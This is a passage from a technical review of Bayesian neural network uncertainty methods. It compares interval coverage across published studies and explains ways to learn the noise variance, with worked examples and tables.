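The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the most probable set of weights, matching the curvature of the log posterior there in every direction. This keeps the correlations between weights, so it would be exact in the two-unit example. In a real network, it can make intervals too narrow because it ignores other peaks of the posterior, or too wide because its Gaussian may spread to weights that fit the data badly. The full covariance matrix for 10,401 weights has 108 million entries, so software usually approximates the matrix too.

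SWAG also starts from a trained network. It continues gradient descent with a fairly large step size, records the weights, and fits a Gaussian to them using their average and spread. The step size directly affects this spread, so the same data can give very narrow or very wide intervals.

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step and in each prediction pass. A few hundred or a thousand passes give a spread of outputs. The modeller usually chooses the share of units to switch off, so the uncertainty about the function depends partly on that choice.

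A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights. The networks can reach different peaks of the posterior, and their predictions tend to agree near the data and disagree elsewhere. Each network contributes only the weights at its own peak, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty around them. With five networks, a common number, the standard error of the estimated spread is about 35% of the true spread.

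Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, describe a case that can be calculated exactly and bears on how much it matters if an approximation covers only one peak. They restricted the inner weights of a network with one hidden layer to 200,000 random candidates. For each candidate, the output weights follow Bayesian linear regression, so the predictive distribution is a weighted average of 200,000 Gaussians. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates had a weight in this average above one in a million. In some settings, the predictive distribution had several separate peaks.

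Suppose two equally probable sets of weights predict 0.7 and 1.5, each with a total variance of 0.055. A Laplace approximation at the first would give a 95% interval of 0.7 ± 0.46, which contains only 51% of new observations. With a continuous prior, other weights might give predictions between 0.7 and 1.5, but Fisher and Marzouk point out that an approximation based on one set of weights would still understate the uncertainty.

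### A benchmark with known noise

Staber and Da Veiga compared 13 approximations on four known functions, with 500 training sets for each. The noise variance was known, so none of the methods had to estimate it.

- Problem 1 has training and test inputs over the same range.
- Problem 2 has 100 training points and a gap in the middle that contains a quarter of the test inputs.
- Problem 3 has 82 training points, only two of them in the middle third of the test range.
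- Problem 4 has 120 training points in three clusters, and about two thirds of the test inputs lie between or beyond them.

They tried ten step sizes for most methods. In each cell below, the first figure is the coverage closest to the nominal 95%, and the second is the coverage at the step size with the most accurate predictions.

| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
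| Langevin dynamics | 97% / 71% | 94% / 70% | 92% / 89% | 65% / 19% |
| Langevin dynamics, rescaled steps | 94% / 99% | 96% / 100% | 92% / 91% | 96% / 100% |
| Deep ensemble, 200 networks | 95% / 88% | 96% / 74% | 94% / 82% | 41% / 20% |
| SWAG | 20% / 3% | 27% / 27% | 75% / – | 54% / 54% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% of units off | 83% / 83% | 89% / 89% | 62% / 59% | 23% / 23% |

These figures almost certainly describe intervals for the function, not prediction intervals. On problem 1, where σ = 0.2, even a perfect model could explain only 96% of the variance in noisy test values, but several methods explained 99%. The test values were therefore probably free of noise. SWAG also explained 99%, so its typical error was about 0.1. Intervals that accounted for the noise would have extended at least 0.39 either side of the prediction and contained nearly every true value, whereas SWAG's contained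 3%.

Adding the known noise to those SWAG intervals would have raised their coverage of new observations to roughly 92%, so someone checking them on a test set of noisy measurements would hardly have noticed that the function uncertainty was close to zero.

The best coverage and the best accuracy often came from different step sizes. On problem 1, Langevin dynamics with rescaled steps reached 94% coverage at a setting where it explained only 29% of the variance. On problem 4, its 96% coverage is meaningless because its squared error was about 20,000 times the variance of the test values. The deep ensemble reached 95% coverage on problem 1 with one learning rate and still explained 99% of the variance. But Staber and Da Veiga could identify that learning rate only because they knew the true function, and a laboratory that tuned for accuracy could have ended up with 88% coverage.

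Changing the dropout rate had no consistent effect on coverage. Switching off 30% of the units instead of 10% raised the best coverage from 89% to 96% on problem 2, but lowered it from 62% to 42% on problem 3, where the predictions also became much worse. On problem 1, the Laplace approximation's intervals for the function had 99% coverage, so they were too wide.

Problem 4 gives the clearest evidence against the approximations. Staber and Da Veiga drew its true function from a network with standard Gaussian weights, the same prior that their models used, so the exact posterior would have had the right coverage on average over such functions. Excluding the method with the enormous errors, best coverage ranged from 23% to 84%. A mismatched prior cannot explain the shortfall, though chance may explain some of it because they drew only one function.

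They report no coverage for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they used as the reference for the other methods. The deep ensemble's predictions were among the closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's on problems 1 and 2. Methods whose predictions were close to the reference generally had good coverage, but a close match in the weights did not go with good coverage.

### The creep-life study

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Multivariable Regression for Material Property Prediction*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2023) predicted the base-10 logarithm of the time until an alloy breaks from creep, the slow deformation of a metal under stress. They used five-fold cross-validation on three datasets. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with their mean width in brackets.

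| Method | Titanium, 177 samples | Nickel, 153 samples | Steel, 617 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational network | 75% (0.90) | 88% (0.53) | 95% (0.69) |
| Network sampled with No-U-Turn | 95% (1.77) | 93% (0.61) | 93% (0.30) |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 79% (1.11) | 69% (0.41) | 87% (0.39) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 55% (0.51) | 46% (0.21) | 77% (0.33) |
| Gaussian process | 93% (1.99) | 93% (0.59) | 94% (0.39) |

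On the titanium dataset, the variational and sampled networks were about equally accurate, with root-mean-square errors of 0.47 and 0.45, but the sampled network's intervals were twice as wide. With 177 observations, a 20-point gap in coverage is too large to be due to sampling error.

The sampled network's good coverage depends on an unusually large multiplier. All the network intervals extend three standard deviations of the sampled outputs either side of the mean, and the stated formulas include no noise term. On titanium, the sampled network's half-width is 0.885, or 1.97 times the root-mean-square error, so the multiplier of 3 happens to make up for the missing noise. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, this ratio implies coverage of 95%, and the same calculation reproduces the coverage on nickel and steel to within a percentage point. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, coverage would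 have been only about 75% to 80% on all three datasets.

The two networks differed in architecture and prior as well as in algorithm. The variational one had two layers of 100 units and a prior standard deviation of 0.06 for each weight, while the sampled one had three layers of 10 units and a prior standard deviation of 1. Li and colleagues also multiplied the variational penalty by 0.01. With an ordinary log-likelihood, this is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 100, which makes the posterior much narrower. The study therefore shows that a common way of fitting variational networks gave poor intervals, but not how much the mean-field assumption contributed.

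A further experiment suggests that the sampled network's intervals adapted better to the data. When Li and colleagues added inputs based on the physics of creep, the variational network's error on nickel fell by 45%, but its intervals stayed almost the same width, so their coverage rose to 97%. The sampled network's error fell by 71%, its intervals narrowed by 67%, and their coverage stayed at 93%.

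### Five to fifty labels

Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, worked with even fewer measurements. A language model wrote the weights of a small network m(x) from a description of the task, without seeing any measured values. They then used a·m(x) + b as the mean of a Gaussian process, which modelled the remaining error. These are the coverages of 95% intervals on five alloy datasets:

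| Treatment of the slope a and offset b | 5 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No written network | 76% | 68% |
| Estimated first, then treated as known | 63% | 66% |
| Estimated together with the kernel | 75% | 67% |
| Averaged over | 79% | 69% |

With five labels, treating a and b as known lowered coverage by 16 points, because the same five labels had to determine both. With 20 labels, it lowered coverage by only three points, and even the best treatment fell 26 points short. The process without a written network had almost the same shortfall, so most of the shortfall had other causes. One likely cause is the plug-in hyperparameters discussed in the previous section.

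Bayesian neural networks did worse. Averaged over six tasks at 10 and 20 labels, Monte Carlo dropout had 45% coverage on its own and 39% with the written network as its mean, again with a and b treated as known. Starting training from the written weights raised coverage to 88% and didn't change how well the model ranked the candidates. With 50 labels or more, dropout alone reached 78% coverage, and starting from the written weights raised this to 96% but made the ranking slightly worse.

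### Other recent comparisons

Hosseini and Karimi (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Nonlinear Regression*, compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the No-U-Turn Sampler and variational inference on simulated data. The three methods' predictions were often about equally accurate, but the two samplers gave better calibrated uncertainty than variational inference, especially when the noise had heavy tails or changed with the input. The samplers also took much longer.

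Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) found in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* that an ensemble of five networks was usually the better choice for larger datasets. They predicted the energies of titanium dioxide structures with networks of 2,642 weights. With 1,265 training structures, the mean absolute error was 35 meV per atom for the ensemble and 54 for a mean-field network. The calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, was 0.20 for the ensemble and 0.27 for the mean-field network.

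The mean-field network's uncertainties were too large here, so mean-field inference is not overconfident everywhere. A test set that resembles the training data may not reveal its overconfidence in gaps between training points.

### The role of the weight prior

Far from the data, a network's function uncertainty depends mostly on the prior for its weights, even if the posterior is exact.

A prior that looks reasonable for the weights can imply functions that vary far too much or too little. Staber and Da Veiga gave every weight a standard Gaussian prior. For their network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, this implies a prior standard deviation of about 70 for the function at x = 1, while the true function on problem 1 varied by about 1. The prior for the variational network in the creep-life study was too narrow. Its standard deviation of 0.06 per weight implies a standard deviation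 of less than 0.1 for the function, while the logarithm of titanium creep life had a standard deviation of about 1.1. Scaling the weight variance with the width of each layer, as in the Gaussian process limit, avoids both problems.

The centre of the prior also matters. When Alvi and Arróyave centred a Gaussian prior on the written weights, the rank correlation between Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions and the measured values fell from 0.45 to 0.21. The written network used a few units with large weights and left the rest at zero, where the prior tended to keep them. Using the written network as the mean function was safer, because the fitted slope could shrink the network's contribution if the network was wrong.

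More data do not always remove the influence of the prior. Fisher and Marzouk constructed many sets of inner weights that fitted the training data equally well but predicted different values elsewhere. When they increased the number of inputs, hidden units and training points in proportion, the predictive variance did not shrink.

### How learned noise can hide missing function uncertainty

An overestimated noise variance can compensate for underestimated function uncertainty, but not equally well at every input (as explained in the first section).

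Suppose three quarters of the test inputs are near the training data and one quarter are in a gap. The true noise variance is 0.04. The exact posterior variance of the function is 0.005 near the data and 0.200 in the gap, but the approximation gives 0.002 and 0.020. A modeller then tunes the model's noise variance σ² on held-out points from both regions, and average coverage reaches 95% at σ² = 0.09.

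| | Near the data | In the gap | Average coverage | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation, true σ² = 0.04 | ± 0.40, covers 94% | ± 0.48, covers 67% | 87% | 1.83 |
| Approximation, tuned σ² = 0.09 | ± 0.59, covers 99.5% | ± 0.65, covers 82% | 95% | 1.65 |
| Exact posterior, true σ² = 0.04 | ± 0.42, covers 95% | ± 0.96, covers 95% | 95% | 1.32 |

Tuning σ² improves both the average coverage and the interval score, but it removes only about a third of the difference in score from the exact posterior. The intervals are now 43% too wide near the data and still 32% too narrow in the gap.

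The result depends on which data determine σ². Training points contain no information about errors in a gap between them. If the modeller learned σ² from the training points alone and the curve fitted them well, the estimate would stay near 0.04 and average coverage would stay near 87%. The estimate would rise if the approximation also worsened the fit at the training points.

Farris and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this happens in practice. They tuned the noise scale of each variational network on validation data. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the tuned scale rose from 0.19 to 0.23 for the mean-field network and from 0.18 to 1.03 for a radial network, a variant whose weights share a common random scale. The energies came from a quantum-mechanical calculation, which has almost no random noise, so the noise term must have represented mostly errors in the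 fit. The researchers computed uncertainties from the spread of 20 sampled networks, so a larger noise scale would have affected the intervals by loosening the posterior, not by adding a constant to them.

With the smaller training set, the radial network had the lowest calibration error of the three methods (0.05) but by far the worst negative log-likelihood (58, compared with −3.3 for the ensemble). Some of its predictions had very small uncertainty but were badly wrong, and average calibration did not show this.

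In the example above, 100 test points would be enough to suggest that the intervals are wrong. With the tuned σ², four or five of the 25 points in the gap would typically fall outside their intervals, and at most one of the 75 points near the data would. If the intervals had the correct coverage, four or more points in the gap would fall outside their intervals only about 3% of the time.

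## Ways to learn one noise variance in a Bayesian neural network

Researchers can learn the noise variance σ² by tuning it on held-out points (as in the previous example), sampling it along with the weights, fitting an approximate distribution to it, or choosing the value that makes the training data most probable. These methods give nearly the same answer when data is plentiful, but with 20 points their answers can differ several-fold, even on the same network. This section assumes that the noise variance is constant.

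### Sampling the noise level with the weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can update the noise level σ together with the weights w in each round. It usually works with log σ, which keeps σ positive. The potential energy is then −log p(w) − log p(σ) − log p(D | w, σ), plus a small correction for the change of variable. Each retained sample is a pair (wᵢ, σᵢ), and the 95% prediction interval is the middle 95% of the observations simulated from these pairs.

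Allec and Ziatdinov do this with the No-U-Turn Sampler, but often for only part of the network. They first train an ordinary network, then freeze most of its layers and sample σ and the remaining weights, with each weight's prior centred on its trained value. This saves a lot of computation, but it probably makes σ too small when data are scarce, because the frozen weights have already fitted some of the noise and are treated as known. In linear regression with ten measurements and five coefficients, treating all the coefficients as known while averaging over σ² gave only 82% coverage.

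The older approach alternates between two steps. Lampinen and Vehtari (2001), in *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks*, give σ² an inverse-gamma prior, which acts like ν earlier measurements with a mean squared error of σ₀². If the current weights leave a residual sum of squares RSS(w) on n points, then

σ² | w, D = (νσ₀² + RSS(w)) / χ²,

where χ² is a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with ν + n degrees of freedom.

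1. Holding the weights fixed, draw a new σ² from this formula. This is a Gibbs step, a draw from the exact distribution of one quantity given all the others.
2. Holding σ² fixed, update the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
3. Repeat, and keep the pairs.

The formula is exact no matter how nonlinear the network is, because σ² depends on the weights only through RSS(w). For example, if there are 20 data points and RSS(w) is 0.8, a typical draw of σ² with the values that Lampinen and Vehtari used (σ₀ = 0.05, ν = 0.5) is 0.801/20.5 = 0.039.

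The alternation can need many rounds when the network is flexible. In linear regression with 20 points, 12 coefficients and a prior proportional to 1/σ², successive values of σ² have a correlation of 12/18, or 0.67, even if step 2 draws fresh weights each time. A thousand rounds therefore give about as much information about σ² as 200 independent draws.

### A variational distribution for the noise variance

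*On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (Monemi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) extends mean-field variational inference to the noise variance. It sets σ² = log(1 + e^S), which is positive for any real S, and gives S a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_S and standard deviation τ_S. For example, μ_S = −3.2 and τ_S = 0.4 put σ² between 0.018 and 0.086 with 95% probability.

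Training works as in ordinary mean-field inference, with S treated as one more weight. Each step also draws S = μ_S + τ_S ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and uses the resulting σ² in the log-likelihood. The penalty includes the extra term log q(S) − log p(S), where q is the fitted distribution and p is the prior. The step then updates μ_S and τ_S along with the other means and standard deviations.

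The method adds two numbers to the network, so it needs almost no extra computation. To compute the interval, the modeller samples weights and S from the fitted distribution and simulates observations as before.

With an inverse-gamma prior on σ² and q(w) held fixed, the best distribution for σ² is also inverse-gamma, and computing it requires only the average of RSS(w) over sampled weights. Monemi and colleagues argue that closed-form updates with this prior are intractable in deep networks, but that is true only of the weights. The transformation is still convenient because it allows any prior and fits into ordinary gradient training.

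### Maximising a Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood

The Laplace approximation also gives an approximate marginal likelihood. For d weights with prior precision α, as Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, write it (with 1/σ² for their noise precision):

log p(D) ≈ (d/2) log α − (n/2) log(2πσ²) − RSS/(2σ²) − (α/2) Σw² − ½ log|H|.

Here H = JᵀJ/σ² + αI, and J holds the derivative of each training prediction with respect to each weight. The modeller alternates between training the weights and updating the two hyperparameters:

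- γ = d − α tr(H⁻¹)
- α = γ / Σw²
- σ² = RSS / (n − γ)

The last line is the correction for the effective number of parameters from the exact calculation. The interval is f(x∗) ± 1.96 √(σ² + j∗ᵀH⁻¹j∗), where j∗ is the vector of derivatives at the new input. The formula uses a single value of σ² and doesn't account for the uncertainty in it.

The formula also shows how much the marginal likelihood protects against the estimate of σ² collapsing towards zero. Halving σ² raises the second term by 0.35n and lowers the last by about 0.35γ. If the network fits the data almost perfectly, RSS hardly matters, and the only remaining protection is the prior, which keeps the weights small. As γ approaches n, the approximation barely changes with σ².

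MacKay's original procedure retrained the network after every hyperparameter update. Online versions update the hyperparameters during training, before the weights have reached a peak of the posterior, so the Laplace approximation is not strictly valid. Lin and colleagues showed that the online objective is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of a linear model, obtained by linearizing the network at its current weights. The bound equals this marginal likelihood once training converges. As a check, the network's final weights should be close to the linear model's best weights.

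On five standard datasets, with one layer of 50 hidden units, the online method had the best or nearly the best test log-likelihood. Most of the gain over fixed hyperparameters came from more accurate predictions. The approximate marginal likelihood peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its lowest point, so stopping at the peak would have ended training too soon.

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) used training sets that grew from one point to 200. Online tuning again gave better test log-likelihoods than training with a fixed prior precision. Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning the noise variance, because the prior precision changed too.

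Approximating H by its diagonal can overestimate γ. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, each has a diagonal entry of 100 in JᵀJ/σ², and α = 1. The data determine only the sum, and the full matrix gives γ = 1.00, but the diagonal alone gives 1.98. For a network with 151 weights trained on 20 measurements, the diagonal version of γ can exceed 20, which makes the noise estimate negative.

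In *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) blame the diagonal approximation for poor results with 29 training points. On Boston house prices, the root-mean-square error was 9.6 for the Laplace approximation and 5.8 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### A gamma distribution over the noise precision

Probabilistic backpropagation, the method that Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced, keeps an independent Gaussian for each weight and a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b for the noise precision 1/σ². It processes one observation at a time:

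1. Pass the means and variances of the weights forward through the network to get a mean m and a variance v for the output.
2. Calculate the probability density of the observation under a Gaussian with mean m and variance b/(a − 1) + v.
3. Repeat the calculation with a increased by one and by two. The ratios of the three densities give the new mean and variance of the precision, and so the new a and b.
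4. Use the gradient of the log density to update the weights.

The term b/(a − 1) is the average of σ² over the gamma distribution. The method therefore averages over the noise variance, but it replaces the resulting Student-t distribution with a Gaussian of the same variance. The 95% interval is m ± 1.96 √(b/(a − 1) + v).

Hernández-Lobato and Adams scale the outputs to unit variance and use a prior with a = b = 6, which is equivalent to 12 earlier observations of noise with variance 1. They call this prior weakly informative because their datasets have many more than 12 observations, but it is strong for a small dataset. Suppose the true σ² is 0.04, the curve is known, and 20 errors have a mean square of 0.04. The exact posterior then has a = 16 and b = 6.4, and its mean noise variance is 0.43, more than ten times the true value.

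In practice the algorithm passes over the data many times and treats each observation as new every time. Hernández-Lobato and Adams used 40 passes for a toy problem with 20 points, and with that many the same calculation gives a = 406 and b = 22. The noise variance is now 0.054, which is much better, but the distribution implies that the precision is known to within 5%, whereas 20 errors can determine it only to within about 32%. Hernández-Lobato and Adams warn that too many passes make the variances too small. On a small dataset, the number of passes therefore influences the intervals as much as the prior does.

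### Estimating the noise from residuals

The simplest method fits the network by least squares and sets σ² to the mean squared training residual, as *Variational Variance* (2020) describes for constant noise. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains a second network on the squared residuals. Its derivation assumes that the fitted mean is unbiased, and if the noise were constant, its likelihood would again give the mean squared residual as the estimate. Neither method corrects for the noise that the first network has already fitted.

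The noise variance can be estimated from squared residuals on held-out points by subtracting the function variance, since those prediction errors contain both noise and function uncertainty. On training points, the function variance should be added instead. In least squares, a training point with leverage h has residual variance σ²(1 − h) and function variance σ²h, which sum to σ².

Suppose a flexible network behaves like a least-squares fit with 12 coefficients on 20 points, so each leverage is 0.6, and the true σ² is 0.04. The mean squared training residual is then 0.016 on average, and the function variance is 0.024. The last column gives the coverage of a 95% interval at a new input with the same function variance, if each estimate equals its average value:

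| Estimate of σ² | Calculation | Value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | 0.016 | 0.016 | 88% |
| Training residuals minus function variance | 0.016 − 0.024 | −0.008, raised to a floor of 0.0001 | 77% |
| Training residuals plus function variance | 0.016 + 0.024 | 0.040 | 95% |
| Leave-one-out errors | 0.100 | 0.100 | 99.4% |
| Leave-one-out errors minus function variance | 0.100 − 0.060 | 0.040 | 95% |

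The function variance in the last row is larger because each prediction comes from a fit without that point.

The two correct estimates depend on having the right function variance. If an approximation to the weight posterior gives only half of it, the sum in the third row is 0.028 instead of 0.040. Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate by chance. With ten held-out points, an expected squared error of 0.064 and a function variance of 0.024, the probability of this is about 4%, even if the errors are independent.

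Some researchers deliberately set a floor on the noise variance. For their fixed-variance comparison, Monemi and colleagues set the noise variance to the training error of an ordinary network, but never below 20% of the variance of the training outputs, because the network had overfitted. On standardised outputs, that floor corresponds to σ = 0.45. It prevents the noise variance from collapsing, but it is a guess rather than an estimate.

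A noise variance estimated from the likelihood of test data can also be too high. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise variances between 0.07 and 0.58 on seven datasets from the average negative log-likelihood L, using σ² ≈ e^(2L − 1)/(2π). For a well-calibrated Gaussian prediction with constant variance, this formula gives the total predictive variance, so it overstates the noise when uncertainty about the function is not negligible.

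Cross-validation can choose σ² more directly. The modeller refits the network with each candidate value on nine tenths of the data, predicts the rest, and keeps the value with the highest average log density on the held-out points. This accounts for the effect of σ² on both the fitted curve and the interval width. It is also the method most likely to inflate σ² to make up for missing function uncertainty, because the score depends on the total predictive variance and not on how much of it is noise.

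### What independence costs

| Method | Treatment of σ² | Dependence between weights and σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sampling or Gibbs steps | Averages | Kept |
| Variational distribution | Averages | Ignored |
| Laplace marginal likelihood | Plugs in | – |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | Averages, with a Gaussian in place of Student-t | Ignored |
| Residuals or cross-validation | Plugs in | – |

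In the exact posterior, the weights and σ² are dependent. The larger the noise, the further the weights can plausibly be from the best fit, which allows a wider range of curves. A distribution of the form q(w)q(σ²) cannot represent this dependence.

Linear regression shows exactly how much coverage is lost by treating the noise variance as independent of the weights. With a flat prior on p coefficients and a prior proportional to 1/σ² on the noise variance, the best independent approximation gives the noise precision the correct mean, (n − p)/RSS, but n degrees of freedom instead of n − p, so its distribution is too narrow. For ten measurements and five coefficients, at an input with average leverage, the 95% interval covers about 91% of new observations. Plugging in the unbiased variance estimate gives 89% coverage, and the exact posterior gives 95%. Assuming independence therefore loses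 most of the coverage gained by averaging over the noise variance, even if the approximation keeps every correlation between the weights.

### Origins and software

MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* brought marginal-likelihood methods to neural networks in 1992. A year later, Thodberg described the framework as four levels of inference, one of which estimates both the noise scale and its uncertainty. Most later implementations keep only the estimate of the noise scale.

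Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) developed the method of alternating Gibbs steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Researchers have since applied it outside machine learning, for example in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease* (2014). Variational methods go back to Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, which added adjustable Gaussian noise to the weights. That noise represents uncertainty about the function, not measurement error.

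Code exists for each of the Bayesian methods. Neal's programs are in the Flexible Bayesian Modeling package. Allec and Ziatdinov's NeuroBayes samples σ by default, in both fully and partially Bayesian networks. *Laplace Redux* (2021) accompanies a library for the Laplace approximation and describes online tuning that needs no validation set. Monemi and colleagues published their variational code as vbnet. Hernández-Lobato and Adams released probabilistic backpropagation in C and in Theano, an older Python library.

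### Priors for standardised outputs

Scaling the training outputs to mean zero and variance one makes priors easier to judge. A σ near 1 means that the inputs explain almost nothing, and a σ of 0.32 means that they explain about 90% of the variance. The table compares four priors mentioned in this section with the log-normal one from the sensor example:

| Prior | Median σ | σ below 0.05 | σ from 0.05 to 1 | σ above 1 |
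|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal for σ, scale 1 | 0.67 | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Inverse-gamma for σ², σ₀ = 0.05, ν = 0.5 | 0.12 | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| σ² = log(1 + e^S), S ~ N(0, 100) | 0.83 | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| Gamma(6, 6) for 1/σ² | 1.03 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Log-normal for σ, median 0.3, factor of two | 0.30 | 0.5% | 95% | 4% |

The third prior, which Monemi and colleagues used for one of their experiments, looks vague but puts three quarters of its probability on values that are either very small or larger than the total variation in the data. Under the gamma prior, the probability that σ is below 0.5 is about three in a million.

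For a small dataset, the log-normal prior is a sensible starting point, with its median moved to the value earlier work suggests. Lampinen and Vehtari recommend using measurement accuracy or repeated experiments to find the smallest reasonable noise variance. They report that results are usually not very sensitive to priors at this level, but advise checking this, which matters more with 20 points than it did in most of the studies behind their claim.

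*A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* proposes flat priors instead, partly because they allow a simpler sampler. A prior proportional to 1/σ² is unsafe when the network can fit every training point exactly, as it was for a Gaussian process.

### Checking the posterior for σ

To check whether the prior on σ dominates the data, one can plot the prior and posterior together, then refit with the prior median doubled and halved. If the interval widths rise and fall with the median, the data provide little information about the noise. A gamma prior allows a quicker check. Its shape a is equivalent to 2a earlier observations, which should be compared with the n − γ degrees of freedom left in the data, not with n. In the residual example, 20 points leave 8 degrees of freedom, so a prior equivalent to 12 observations outweighs the data.

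The signs of a collapsed noise estimate are a σ close to its floor or to the bottom of its prior, and training residuals far smaller than the scatter between repeated measurements. Restarting from σ = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 often shows whether another solution exists. Mapping the marginal likelihood over σ² and the prior precision is better still, because it shows both solutions and how they compare. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) includes such a map for a toy problem, with σ² from 0.001 to 10, in which the approximate marginal likelihood is lower for the overfitted networks.

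**A sampler that has not mixed.** Run at least four chains from different starting values of σ, and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. The usual statistic, R̂, is approximately

√(1 + variance of the chain means / average variance within a chain).

R̂ should be very close to 1, and a common limit is 1.01. Suppose two chains settle around σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, and log σ has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. Then R̂ for log σ is 4.0, and neither chain's intervals are trustworthy.

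R̂ is much more useful for log σ and for the predictions at a few inputs, including some far from the data, than for individual weights. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so chains can have different values for every weight and still give identical predictions. Small values of σ can be hard to sample, because the region of plausible weights becomes very narrow there and the sampler's steps may be too large to enter it. A chain may then look well mixed only because it has missed that part of the posterior.

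## Comparisons of learned and fixed noise variance

Whether learning the noise variance σ² improves coverage depends on the fixed value it replaces. If that value is far too small, almost any learned value will look better. Researchers seldom report how far their fixed value was from the true variance, and many change something else in the model at the same time.

### The riboflavin experiments

Monemi and colleagues made the most direct comparison on a small dataset in a 2025 paper (revised in 2026). Their data are 71 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with the activity of 4,088 genes as inputs and the production of riboflavin (vitamin B2) as the output. They trained on 56 randomly chosen samples, tested on the other 15, and repeated this ten times. Both Bayesian networks used mean-field variational inference. One had a fixed noise variance σ², while the other fitted a distribution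 to σ² and averaged over it.

The comparison had two versions. The first reduced the genes to ten principal components, which are weighted combinations that capture most of the variation, and used hidden layers of 10 and 15 units. The second used all 4,088 genes, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and a prior that pulls most weights close to zero. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 95%. Standard errors are in brackets.

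| Inputs | Noise variance | Mean squared prediction error | Mean width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten components | Learned | 0.79 (0.08) | 4.50 (0.07) | 98% (1.0) |
| Ten components | Fixed | 1.40 (0.18) | 2.82 (0.04) | 80% (3.0) |
| All genes | Learned | 0.31 (0.06) | 3.84 (0.04) | 100% (0) |
| All genes | Fixed | 0.36 (0.06) | 1.34 (0.02) | 72% (4.9) |

For comparison, an ordinary network had a squared error of 0.92 on the ten components, and an ordinary network with dropout had a squared error of 0.49 on all the genes. Learning σ² clearly improved accuracy with ten components, but with all the genes the gain was smaller than its standard error.

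Each split has only 15 test points, and the 150 predictions from the ten splits involve only about 64 different samples. With 64 independent points, a coverage of 80% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the fixed networks' shortfall is too large to be chance. The learned network's 98% is only about one standard error above 95%, so coverage alone can't show whether its intervals are too wide.

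### Comparing the widths with the prediction errors

If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, a 95% interval should be 3.92 times as wide as the root-mean-square prediction error.

| | Root-mean-square error | Width needed | Actual width | Coverage this implies | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten components, learned | 0.89 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 99% | 98% |
| Ten components, fixed | 1.18 | 4.64 | 2.82 | 77% | 80% |
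| All genes, learned | 0.55 | 2.17 | 3.84 | 99.9% | 100% |
| All genes, fixed | 0.60 | 2.35 | 1.34 | 74% | 72% |

The implied coverages are close to the reported ones, so the Gaussian assumption seems reasonable. The intervals with fixed noise variance are about 40% too narrow in both experiments. Those with learned noise variance are 29% too wide with ten components and 76% too wide with all the genes.

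The interval score shows which of these errors is worse. With ten components, the fixed intervals miss 20% of observations and the learned ones 2%. Each miss costs 40 times its distance from the interval. If the average miss distance d were the same for both, the scores would be equal when

2.82 + 8d = 4.50 + 0.8d,

which gives d = 0.23. With Gaussian errors, the fixed network's average miss would be about 0.58, so the learned intervals score better, at roughly 4.7 against 7.5. With all the genes, the scores would be equal at d = 0.22 and the expected miss is 0.30. The learned intervals still score better, but by less (3.8 against 4.7).

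The fixed network's poor score with all the genes is due more to the value chosen for σ² than to fixing it. With intervals of the right width for its errors, it would have scored about 2.8, well below the learned network's 3.8. With ten components, the right width would have improved its score only to 5.5, because its predictions were less accurate.

More accurate predictions also explain part of the gain in coverage with ten components. If the network with fixed noise variance had kept its narrow intervals but matched the accuracy of the network with learned variance, its coverage would have risen from 77% to about 89%. The learned-variance network's wider intervals account for the rest of the gain. With all the genes, better accuracy would have added only three percentage points.

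In the journal version, Monemi and colleagues also argue that averaging over σ² is better than a plug-in estimate because it gives the predictive distribution heavier tails, and they cite their coverage results as evidence. But they didn't test a plug-in version of the learned model. With about 50 degrees of freedom, heavier tails would widen a 95% interval by only 2% or 3%. The learned intervals were 59% wider than the fixed ones with ten components and 186% wider with all the genes, so nearly all the extra width must come from a larger estimate of the predictive variance.

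### Where the fixed value came from

Monemi and colleagues set the fixed σ² to an ordinary network's training error, with a floor of one fifth of the output variance. They chose this rule by trial and error to get the best performance from the fixed model, but don't say whether they judged performance by prediction error or by coverage.

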